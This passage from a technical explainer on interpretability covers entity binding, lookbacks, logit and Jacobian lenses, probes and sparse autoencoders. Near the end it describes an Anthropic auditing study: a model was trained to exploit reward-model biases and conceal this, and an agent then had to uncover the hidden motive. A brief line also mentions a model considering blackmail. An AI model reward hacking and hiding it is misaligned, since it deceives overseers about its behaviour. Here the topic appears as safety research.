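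When the templated text began with "Always answer the opposite," the model's answers gave all six facts in only 7% of cases, while the probe still scored 98%. The instruction changed how the model answered but left the pairings in the stream intact.

With three people, the matching scores didn't clearly separate the second person from the third. Swapping tags in the same subspace still worked for those two, so the scores are noisier than the tags themselves.

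### Lookbacks

Matching tags identify the city the model should choose, but the model still has to move the word "Rome" to the end of the prompt. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called a *lookback*, in which the model copies reference information to two tokens. One copy, the *address*, is stored alongside the *payload*, which is information the model may need later. The other, the *pointer*, goes to the token that will need the payload. The pointer produces a query that matches the address's key, and attention then copies the payload to that token.

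The running prompt would take two lookbacks. While reading the second sentence, the model copies "second person" to the stream at "Rome", next to the tag "second city". The question then produces a pointer to the second person, which the first lookback uses to retrieve "second city". The second lookback uses that tag as its pointer and retrieves "Rome".

Prakash and colleagues tested this with stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. Their most informative experiment can be adapted to the running prompt by adding a second prompt, "Bob lives in Oslo. Alice lives in Cairo. Where does Bob live?" A researcher patches the stream at the second prompt's last token into the original run. If that stream already contains the answer, the model will output "Oslo". If it contains only a pointer to the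 first city, the model will output "Paris", which is wrong for both prompts.

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, patches between layers 34 and 52 redirected the pointer in this way. Patches after layer 56 carried over the answer itself. The model therefore seems to fetch the answer between layers 52 and 56.

Patching can easily miss a pointer. When Prakash and colleagues swapped the characters' and objects' order information, they saw the predicted effect only if they froze the residual streams at the drinks. Otherwise, the swap changed the address and the pointer together, so they still matched. The same cancellation occurred when Feng and Steinhardt swapped both sets of tags. A model may therefore use the patched information even when the patch has no effect.

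These experiments used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, each with only two characters. In such short texts, retrieving "the second city" gives the same answer as retrieving "Bob's city".

### What happens in long lists?

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed prompts that separate these possibilities. An equivalent example with cities would start from this text: "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome, Carol lives in Oslo, and Dan lives in Cairo. Where does Dan live?" The second text is "Bob lives in Paris, Alice lives in Oslo, Carol lives in Rome, and Dan lives in Cairo. Where does Alice live?" Patching the last token's stream from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves the answer, gives a different result for each mechanism:

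| Mechanism | What the patched stream specifies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Rome |
| Lexical | The pair containing "Alice" | Paris |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "Oslo" | Oslo |

They applied this test to nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups. The positional mechanism dominated at the start and end of a list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms became more important. When none of the three mechanisms predicted the answer, the model usually chose a group close to the one the positional mechanism indicated.

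Some questions require the reflexive mechanism. For "Who lives in Rome?", the answer "Bob" comes before "Rome" in the text. Attention can't draw on later tokens, so the stream at "Bob" can't contain anything about Rome. The stream at "Rome" stores a pointer to "Bob", which the model retrieves to answer the question.

Such a pointer is hard to distinguish from the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore patched the residual stream from one text into another that didn't contain the first text's answer. Patching just before retrieval didn't make the model give the missing word, but patching one layer later did. So the earlier stream held information that the model could use only if the word was in the text.

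They then modelled the score of the answer in group $i$ as a sum of the three mechanisms:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_R]$$

The positional term is a bell curve around group $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on where that group is in the list. The other two terms each favour a single group, $i_L$ or $i_R$, with a weight that also depends on that group's place in the list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's probabilities scored 0.95 against those of Gemma 2 2B after patching. Always choosing group $i_P$ scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

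Filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and blurred the positional one. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Models vary widely in how many pairs they can handle. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 30 open models on lists of pairs followed by distracting text. With just one pair, Pythia-70M's accuracy was 7%, barely above the 4% expected by chance. Three models reached the test's maximum of 24 pairs: OLMo-1-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and the older OPT-6.7B.

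A model may still hold the right pairing when it answers wrongly. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested models on eight pairs followed by 64 random tokens. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe on the last token's stream still found the right answer about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight. In a similar task with six pairs, steering the stream towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models. Steering in random directions corrected far fewer errors.

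In some failures, then, the stream already contains evidence for the right answer, but the model outputs a wrong one. But in about two thirds of failures, the probe was wrong too. In those cases, the model may have lost the pairing earlier or held it in a form the probe couldn't decode.

### Tags or tensor products?

Additive tags work only because the model keeps the words at separate positions. If it added all four tagged vectors together, the total would be the same whichever person lived in Rome, just as you can't tell who treated whom from a sum of fillers and roles.

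With tags, the multiplication happens later, when attention compares a query with a key. This fits Dhayalkar's comparison of attention to a TPR spread over the text, with tags as roles and cities as fillers.

Some of the evidence fits both tags and a TPR held in a single vector. A TPR whose neighbouring roles have similar vectors, for example, would also lead the model to confuse neighbouring pairs in a long list. The lookback experiment distinguishes the two. If the last token's stream held a TPR of the whole text, patching it from the second prompt would bring in "Oslo" along with Bob, and the model could answer "Oslo". It answers "Paris", which requires a pointer that attention follows back to the original text.

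*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) offers evidence for the same conclusion. Llama-3.1-70B read about boxes whose contents changed, and probes couldn't consistently recover the contents of all the boxes from the last token's residual stream. This evidence is weaker because the probes may have missed a more complicated encoding.

A token can still hold information about more than one entity. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes separate slots for the current and previous entities within a single token. The models could use the previous-entity slot to work out order or detect a conflict, but not to answer a question like "Who's the tall person in the list?", even though the slot contained the necessary information. These slots resemble roles in a small tensor product representation (TPR), so a model may combine bound codes within a token with lookups across tokens.

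It's also unclear whether the tag on an individual word is purely additive. If it is, changing from the first tag to the second should shift the vectors for "Alice" and "Bob" by exactly the same amount. The way to check is to compare the two shifts:

$$(x_{\text{Bob},1} - x_{\text{Bob},0}) - (x_{\text{Alice},1} - x_{\text{Alice},0})$$

For an additive tag, this is zero. For a TPR with a matrix $M_k$ for each role, it is $(M_1 - M_0)(f_{\text{Bob}} - f_{\text{Alice}})$, which is generally not zero.

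Feng and Steinhardt's swaps used a shift averaged over many names, so they don't settle this. Their near-perfect results show that the shared part of the shift is enough to redirect the lookup, but a TPR can also produce a shared shift if all the name vectors have something in common. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a stricter swap, which estimates the tags from half of the entities and applies them to the other half. This guards against tags that work only for particular names, but it still relies on an average. A better test would patch only the name-specific remainder in the formula above. If the tag is purely additive, this patch shouldn't change which city the model chooses.

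## How can an intermediate layer be read in the model's own vocabulary?

A *lens* turns the residual stream at any layer and position into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. Unlike the binding experiments, it doesn't require carefully matched prompts or a guess about what the stream contains, so researchers can use it to see what might be there before deciding what to test.

The unembedding already produces such a list from the final stream. An intermediate stream still lacks the later layers' writes, so a lens needs a map that stands in for those layers. With a matrix $M_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, a lens has the form

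$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding and Norm is the model's final normalisation. The four main lenses differ only in $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$.

| Lens | Map from layer $\ell$ to the output | Cost of fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The identity (no change) | None |
| Tuned lens | A learned matrix and constant that best predict the model's output | Training on about 65 million tokens |
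| Jacobian lens | The average derivative of present and future final streams | One backward pass per stream dimension, for each of 10 to 1,000 short prompts |
| R-lens | The same average, with altered rules for the backward pass | About the same as the Jacobian lens |

After fitting, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication and the usual unembedding.

### The logit lens

The final stream is $h_\ell$ plus all the later writes. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, sets those writes to zero and unembeds $h_\ell$. In GPT-2, its predictions move fairly steadily towards the model's final answer across layers. Geva and colleagues used the same projection to find "Marvel" and "armor" in the stream at "Iron Man".

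The identity map assumes that a feature keeps the same direction from layer $\ell$ to the end, which isn't guaranteed. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared the covariance of the residual stream at different layers. The covariances differed more between layers that were further apart, and often changed sharply at the final layer.

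The logit lens fails badly on some models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token. It is also biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions and compared them with the model's own average. The two average distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas those of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

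A token can rank highly because the lens favours it on every input. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a test that controls for this in a language model that receives image patches as input. The test measures how often "dog" outranks "cat" on dog patches, minus how often it does so on cat patches. With the logit lens, "dog" outranked "cat" even on cat patches until about layer 45. The Jacobian lens could distinguish the two animals starting at the first layer. But this advantage didn't carry over to three Qwen models, where the logit lens was better in late layers and neither lens revealed much in early ones.

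### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant $b_\ell$ for each layer. The matrix corrects for the drift in directions, and the constant supplies what later layers add on average. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell)\big)$$

which measures how far the lens's prediction is from the model's final one. Each map starts as the identity and trains for 250 steps on about 262,000 tokens each.

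The tuned lens predicts the output much better than the logit lens, with much less bias towards particular tokens. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked about as well on conversations with Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) uses a tuned lens on a model with unusually interpretable neurons and sees abstract content several layers earlier than with the logit lens.

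But a lens that predicts the answer well may not show what the stream contains. If the stream at some layer contains "Mars" and the model will eventually answer "red", the tuned lens is trained to show "red".

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at Anthropic in July 2026. It measures how a small change in the stream at one layer would change the final stream, at the same position and at later ones. For a single prompt and pair of positions, a matrix of derivatives called the *Jacobian* describes this effect. The lens averages these matrices:

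$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; s \le r}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial h_L^{(r)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(s)}}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $s$ is the position where the change happens, $r$ is a position where it has an effect, and $h_L$ is the final stream. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity.

To fit the lens, a researcher runs each prompt through the model and then does one *backward pass*, the procedure used in training to calculate derivatives, for each coordinate of the final stream. Each backward pass gives one row of $J_\ell$ for every layer. The standard recipe uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but the J-lens beat the logit and tuned lenses with only ten sequences. For a model with 5,120 dimensions, 25 prompts require 128,000 backward passes, which can run in batches. Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last block sometimes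 added noise.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". When the residual stream was read partway through "crookedly", the top tokens included "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, they switched to "edly", the rest of the word. Nothing about the calculation appeared in the output.

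The J-lens also assigns each vocabulary token a direction in the stream, and sparse combinations of these directions make up J-space. Separate causal tests are needed to show that the model uses a token read from the stream.

### Why does the tuned lens skip to the answer?

On a prompt that asks for the colour of Mars without naming the planet, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed fragments such as "vah" until about 58% of the way through the model, and "Mars" and "red" in later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards, and "Mars" appeared only further down its list, if at all.

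For example, suppose the stream contains "Mars" with strength $m$, which is 1 in 1% of contexts and 0 in the rest. A later MLP writes "red" with strength $4\,\text{ReLU}(m - 0.5)$, which is 2 when "Mars" is present and 0 otherwise. "Mars" stays in the stream unchanged.

In a linear regression from the middle layer to the final stream, "red" rises by 2 whenever "Mars" rises by 1. When the middle layer contains "Mars", the regression therefore predicts "Mars" with strength 1 and "red" with strength 2, so it ranks "red" first. This correctly predicts the final stream, but the middle layer doesn't contain "red" yet.

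The derivative of "red" with respect to "Mars" is 4 when the MLP's neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. The neuron is inactive in 99% of contexts, so the average derivative is 0.04. The J-lens therefore gives "Mars" a strength of 1 and "red" a strength of 0.04.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, gives a similar explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested. Regression captures whatever later layers usually compute from a concept, while an infinitesimal change is too small to set off that computation. In the example, though, a small change isn't enough by itself. The derivative on the Mars prompt alone is 4, which would put "red" even further ahead. Averaging the derivative over mostly unrelated text removes the later computation.

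The example also depends on how features are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that if activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

where $f$ is the rest of the network. The left side is the average derivative and the right side is the regression slope, so the two methods would give the same matrix. They differ in the example because "Mars" is nearly always absent, which is far from a bell curve. Features in superposition have to be sparse in just this way.

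Yan and colleagues take the result to mean that the J-lens approximates the best linear readout of future final streams. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real activations are far from Gaussian, partly because of massive activations. The objection seems right for middle layers. If the J-lens were close to a regression there, it would probably skip ahead too. In Yan and colleagues' own measurements on Qwen3-8B, the approximation also gets worse further from the output.

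### Which lens recovers hidden steps?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. In each, the model had to work out a concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as the planet in the example. They counted a lens as successful if the concept was among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, then combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score.

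The J-lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on questions that chain two facts and passages that hint at an unnamed concept, and by a much larger margin on translation, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing in the poetry and unnamed-concept sets, where the next token was a line break or a full stop.

The ranking reverses if the goal is to predict the next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. The tuned lens is therefore the best choice of the three for an early guess at the output.

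The lenses also become readable at different depths:

| Depth in the model | What the lenses show |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | None gives reliably meaningful tokens |
| 38–58% | The J-lens begins to find hidden steps; the logit lens mostly doesn't |
| 62–92% | The J-lens and logit lens both find them; the tuned lens tends to show the output |
| Last few layers | All three show the next token |

In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, so the lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely in the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. Its better predictions at those depths therefore mostly reflect which tokens are likely in general and reveal little about the particular text.

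These scores probably understate the J-lens's practical advantage over the logit lens. A concept that appears at 50% depth and is still there at 80% counts as a success for both lenses, although only the J-lens shows when it first appeared. Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens very useful, and it requires no fitting.

### Is the gain just from counting future tokens?

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens corrects for changes between layers and counts effects on later tokens as well as the current one. In a review, Nanda attributes most of the measured gain to counting later tokens. After "Michael Jordan", the next word is unlikely to be "basketball", but it may well come up later, so a lens that counts later tokens should find it more easily. Nanda cites Gurnee and colleagues' own tests, in which a J-lens restricted to the current token was only slightly better than the logit lens.

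Gurnee and colleagues interpret the same tests differently, saying that the variants performed fairly consistently. They also say that the current-token version looked better than the logit lens in earlier layers. Nanda accepts that this advantage may matter in practice and that the scores could miss it.

Yan and colleagues ran a related test on Qwen3-8B, fitting each version of the lens on 200 examples. They counted the layer and position pairs where a hidden concept was among the top ten tokens. They also counted how many consecutive layers, going back from the last, had the correct next token ranked first.

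| Derivatives in the average | Places showing a hidden concept | Final layers showing the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Current token only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| Later tokens only | 15.0 | 0.63 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |

The current-token version kept 91% of the full lens's score for hidden concepts, so future tokens are not essential. But the table doesn't include the logit lens. If the logit lens had scored 16.5, future tokens would still account for most of the gain over it, as Nanda says. The effect of leaving out future tokens also varied by task, lowering the score for multilingual prompts from 40.1 to 33.6 but raising it for misspelled words from 14.4 to 16.1.

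The last row suggests an easy improvement. A few pairs of positions have much larger derivatives than the rest, and including the others in the average seems mostly to add noise. However, the measure gives a lens a higher score for showing a concept in more places, even if the concept is relevant in only some of them.

### A negative result on GPT-2

The first test in a small replication on GPT-2 was whether the logit lens and the J-lens could find the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, where the two were practically tied at the remaining layer. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, whose J-lens was also the worst at predicting the next token.

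The second test measured how well each lens predicted the tokens one to five positions ahead. The J-lens lost there too, which is more of a problem for it because its average includes effects on later tokens. But upcoming tokens are often words like "the" and "of", and predicting them is different from finding a hidden step such as "Mars", which neither test measured.

The J-lens was also fitted on few sequences, first 30 and later 150, but this probably doesn't explain why it did worse than the logit lens. It can work with ten, and going from 30 to 150 hardly changed the result. Which token positions were included mattered more. Leaving out the first 16 tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to 1,900, and leaving out 32 improved it to about 400. Outliers at the start of a text seem to distort the average, but the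 logit lens still did better after this correction.

The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the results may not apply to larger models. Nanda's team reproduced the J-lens's main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. In another small replication, the online tutorial *The Jacobian lens* reports that the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six of the original test sets, scoring 0.78 against 0.43 for misspelled words. So far, the choice of test seems to explain more of the disagreement than the amount of fitting data does, but nobody has shown that the J-lens finds hidden steps in a model as small as GPT-2.

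The GPT-2 experiment also shows that common tokens can easily distort these comparisons. GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds a constant vector that raises the logits of frequent tokens, and both lenses include this vector. Much of their apparent success at layer 0 came from favouring common tokens. When the vector's effect was subtracted, the correct token's median rank at that layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens.

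In another variant, which kept only the largest 1% of the J-lens's entries, the J-lens "won" at seven of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Anyone comparing lenses by rank should therefore also look at the top tokens.

### The R-lens and early layers

The J-lens is noisy in the first third of a model. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether those layers contain little to read or the lens fails there. It may fail because it multiplies the derivatives of all the later layers, so errors could build up over a long chain.

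The R-lens tries to reduce those errors. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which credits it to Blank and colleagues, explains that it runs the same model on the same input but replaces some of the derivatives in the chain. If $D_k$ is the ordinary derivative of step $k$ and $\widetilde{D}_k$ is its replacement, the two lenses are

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[D_L \cdots D_{\ell+1}\big], \qquad R_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\widetilde{D}_L \cdots \widetilde{D}_{\ell+1}\big]$$

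The replacements follow three rules:

- **Normalisation.** The R-lens treats the scale as a constant, as direct logit attribution does.
- **The MLP's nonlinear function.** Many models use $\text{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$, where $\sigma(g)$ lies between 0 and 1. The R-lens treats $\sigma(g)$ as a constant.
- **Products in gated MLPs.** The R-lens halves the derivatives. For the product of $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the ordinary derivatives are 2 and 3, and multiplying them by the inputs gives $2 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 = 12$, twice the true value of 6. Halving them gives 6.

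With all three rules, multiplying a step's input by the replacement gives the step's actual output, whereas multiplying by the ordinary derivative generally doesn't. But $R_\ell$ no longer gives the output's exact response to a small change, which was the original justification for the J-lens.

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains a matching J-lens and R-lens for each of eight models, from 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters. Each lens uses 25 prompts and skips the first four tokens. The R-lens's developers tested it on hidden concepts like those in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison and averaged its success over layers. It did better than the J-lens in every model except the smallest ordinary model and the smallest *mixture-of-experts* model, a type that uses only some of its MLPs for each token. Its lead tended to grow with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash,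 the biggest model tested.

The trend with size is hard to interpret because the R-lens wasn't built the same way for every model. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and one other mixture-of-experts model, the developers tried several versions and chose the one that gave the best readings. This may have increased the lead for the largest model, but it can't explain the lead in the ordinary models, which all used the three standard rules.

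In one example, with the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens showed it from layer 14. At "Jordan" in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000.

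The developers conclude that early layers contain concepts of this kind, but a reading of "Japan" at layer 2 doesn't show that the model has already retrieved the country. The stream there is still mostly the embedding of "sushi", and a lens's map includes some of what later layers usually do. If those layers often turn "sushi" into "Japan", the lens could show "Japan" before the model has retrieved it. Removing the R-lens's direction for a hidden concept usually reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens's, so the direction matters. But removing it might also remove part of "sushi", so this result doesn't settle whether the model had already retrieved "Japan".

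The improvement isn't universal either. *U-Space* (2026) compared the two lenses, fitted on the same data, at measuring a model's uncertainty. The lenses' results were strongly correlated across layers, and the R-lens was no better in early layers.

### What averaging leaves out

An average can hide effects that are large on every single prompt. If a direction raises a token's logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Ostrow and colleagues work out which directions survive. For a direction $v$, the size of its average effect on the final stream is

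$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor is the typical size of the effect on a single token. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later tokens and across contexts. So the J-lens favours directions whose effects are large, steady and similar in different texts. A direction representing the document's topic is likely to have such effects, but the part of speech of the current word changes too quickly.

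Ostrow and colleagues checked this in four open models, on text they hadn't used to fit the lenses. The J-lens's main directions scored higher than random directions on all three factors. They also propose lenses that select effects that vary from token to token, which could recover some of what the standard average removes. A concept's absence from a J-lens readout is therefore weak evidence that the stream doesn't contain it.

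### Concepts without a token of their own

All four lenses can show only tokens in the vocabulary. When a model was considering blackmail, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext", and for "photosynthesis" it showed "phot". A reader who doesn't know the context could misread such fragments. The concepts a lens can show also depend on the tokenizer. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", and Nanda's team found that these often appeared when the model read an ambiguous sentence. An English model may represent the same idea but have no token that could show it.

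Gurnee and colleagues' *template lens* handles longer words. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The lens averages the stream at the end of those passages and calculates

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average for word $w$, $\mu$ is the average over all words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The result is a direction that separates contexts where the word is about to appear from the rest. On questions with a hidden step, the template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words got longer.

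But the template lens also predicts what comes next from the stream, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips the intermediate steps and gives the answer. It also takes more compute, at a few hundred forward passes per word, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

A longer vocabulary still gives only a list of concepts, which doesn't show how the stream binds them together.

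## What can probes, sparse dictionaries and trained describers recover?

A lens reads the stream in a vocabulary fixed in advance. Other methods avoid this limit, but probes need labelled examples, sparse dictionaries rely on few features being active at once, and describers need a second language model to put activations into words.

### Probes

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a text is in French, computes

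$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the stream at one token and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit the labels, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A trained probe costs one dot product per token, so it can run on everything a model reads or writes.

A probe's high score is hard to interpret. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labels on up to 4,097 examples, even random ones. Testing on new examples rules out that kind of memorisation, but the probe may still have learned to do the task itself. Suppose the stream holds "French" and "food" along orthogonal directions, each with strength 0 or 1. A probe that adds the two strengths and subtracts 1.5 gives a positive output for French texts about food and no others, even if no layer of the model combines the two properties.

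A probe can also act as a lookup table. The stream at a word usually still contains the word's identity, so a probe for parts of speech can learn that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It will then do well on new sentences that contain the same words. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to measure this. A researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model can't represent them, so the probe can only score well by memorising words. The probe's *selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech, memorisation could explain most of its success if it scores 92% on random labels, but is a much less likely explanation if it scores 60%.

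Another check is to leave some concepts out of the probe's training data. A probe for parts of speech should still work on nouns and verbs it wasn't trained on. This test is demanding, and failing it doesn't show that the information is absent. That applies to the probes for agent and patient, which didn't transfer to a new pair of nouns.

### Raw or normalised stream?

Layers read a normalised copy of the stream, so a probe on the raw stream gets a different input from the one that the next layer gets. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, tested whether this matters in GPT-2. They used *structural probes*, which try to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence. The probe is a matrix $B$ with 64 rows, and training adjusts it so that

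$$\lVert B(x_i - x_j) \rVert^2 \approx d(i,j)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors for two words and $d(i,j)$ is the number of links between them in the tree. The predicted tree is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

The best probe on the raw stream recovered 77.55% of the links, and the best one on the normalised stream recovered 77.41%. Averaged across depths, probes on the normalised stream scored half a percentage point lower. The gap exceeded 1.5 points only in the deepest layers, where the raw stream's vectors get much longer.

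Vigneaux and colleagues explain why the two could be so close. LayerNorm's bias cancels when the probe subtracts one word's vector from the other's. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gain are both fixed linear maps, so $B$ can include them. That leaves only the division by $\sigma$, which differs from token to token. A yes-or-no probe with no constant $b$ would also be insensitive to this division, because dividing a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. However, the result comes from one small model, and probes that include the first token might be more sensitive to the division because that token has massive activations.

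The probes' scores also varied widely between grammatical relations. They were high for the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary ("was" in "was eaten") and low for links between clauses. In BERT, three factors explained 74% of this variation: how far apart the two words usually are, how much that distance varies, and how varied the governing words are. The third factor suggests that the probe relies partly on particular words rather than on an abstract relation. None of these results appeared in a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, so the probes depend on more than which words tend to occur together.

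### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what its labels describe. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions by compressing each activation into a few active entries and rebuilding it from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $f$ has one number per dictionary entry, often tens of thousands or more, and most of them are zero for any given activation. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the entries' directions, each of length 1. Training minimises

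$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If an activation consists of one feature with strength $a$, the SAE minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. Newer versions avoid this underestimate by keeping only the $k$ largest entries or by using a threshold.

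The penalty can also merge features. Suppose a model writes "animal" along (1, 0) for every animal, and adds "dog" along (0, 1) if the animal is a dog. With one entry for each feature, a dog activates both, and their strengths add to 2. A single entry along (1, 1) can rebuild the same vector with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is lower. Training therefore favours a dictionary whose "animal" entry responds to every animal except dogs. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. Keeping only the $k$ largest entries doesn't remove the incentive, because the merged entry takes one place instead of two.

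In *feature splitting*, one entry in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. For example, an entry for "dog" might split into entries for different breeds. Both sets of entries may describe the activations correctly, so there may be no right size for a dictionary.

### How much does the reconstruction miss?

One way to measure what an SAE misses is to replace the stream at some layer with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. Many papers report the result as *loss recovered*, which compares the increase in loss with the increase from deleting the activation. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, deletion raises it to 12.0, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.3. The SAE has recovered 97% of the loss, but an increase of 0.3 is still large for a language model. Heimersheim estimated that an increase of just 0.05 was like removing a fifth of GPT-2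 Small's parameters.

Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That estimate was for an SAE at a single layer, and tracing a computation requires SAEs at several. Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but noted that converting a loss into compute is difficult. Later SAEs may do better, but whatever the model needs from the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct still can't appear in any list of active entries.

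### Are SAEs useful in practice?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes on the residual stream worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt that weren't in their training data. Probes limited to a few SAE entries did clearly worse on those new kinds of prompt. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. By December 2025 it had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in general, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

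The harmful-intent test wasn't ideal for SAEs, which should be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. If researchers already know what they want to detect and have labels for it, a probe is the obvious choice.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested that case at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to investigate the model and discover that it was exploiting biases it had learned about in training.

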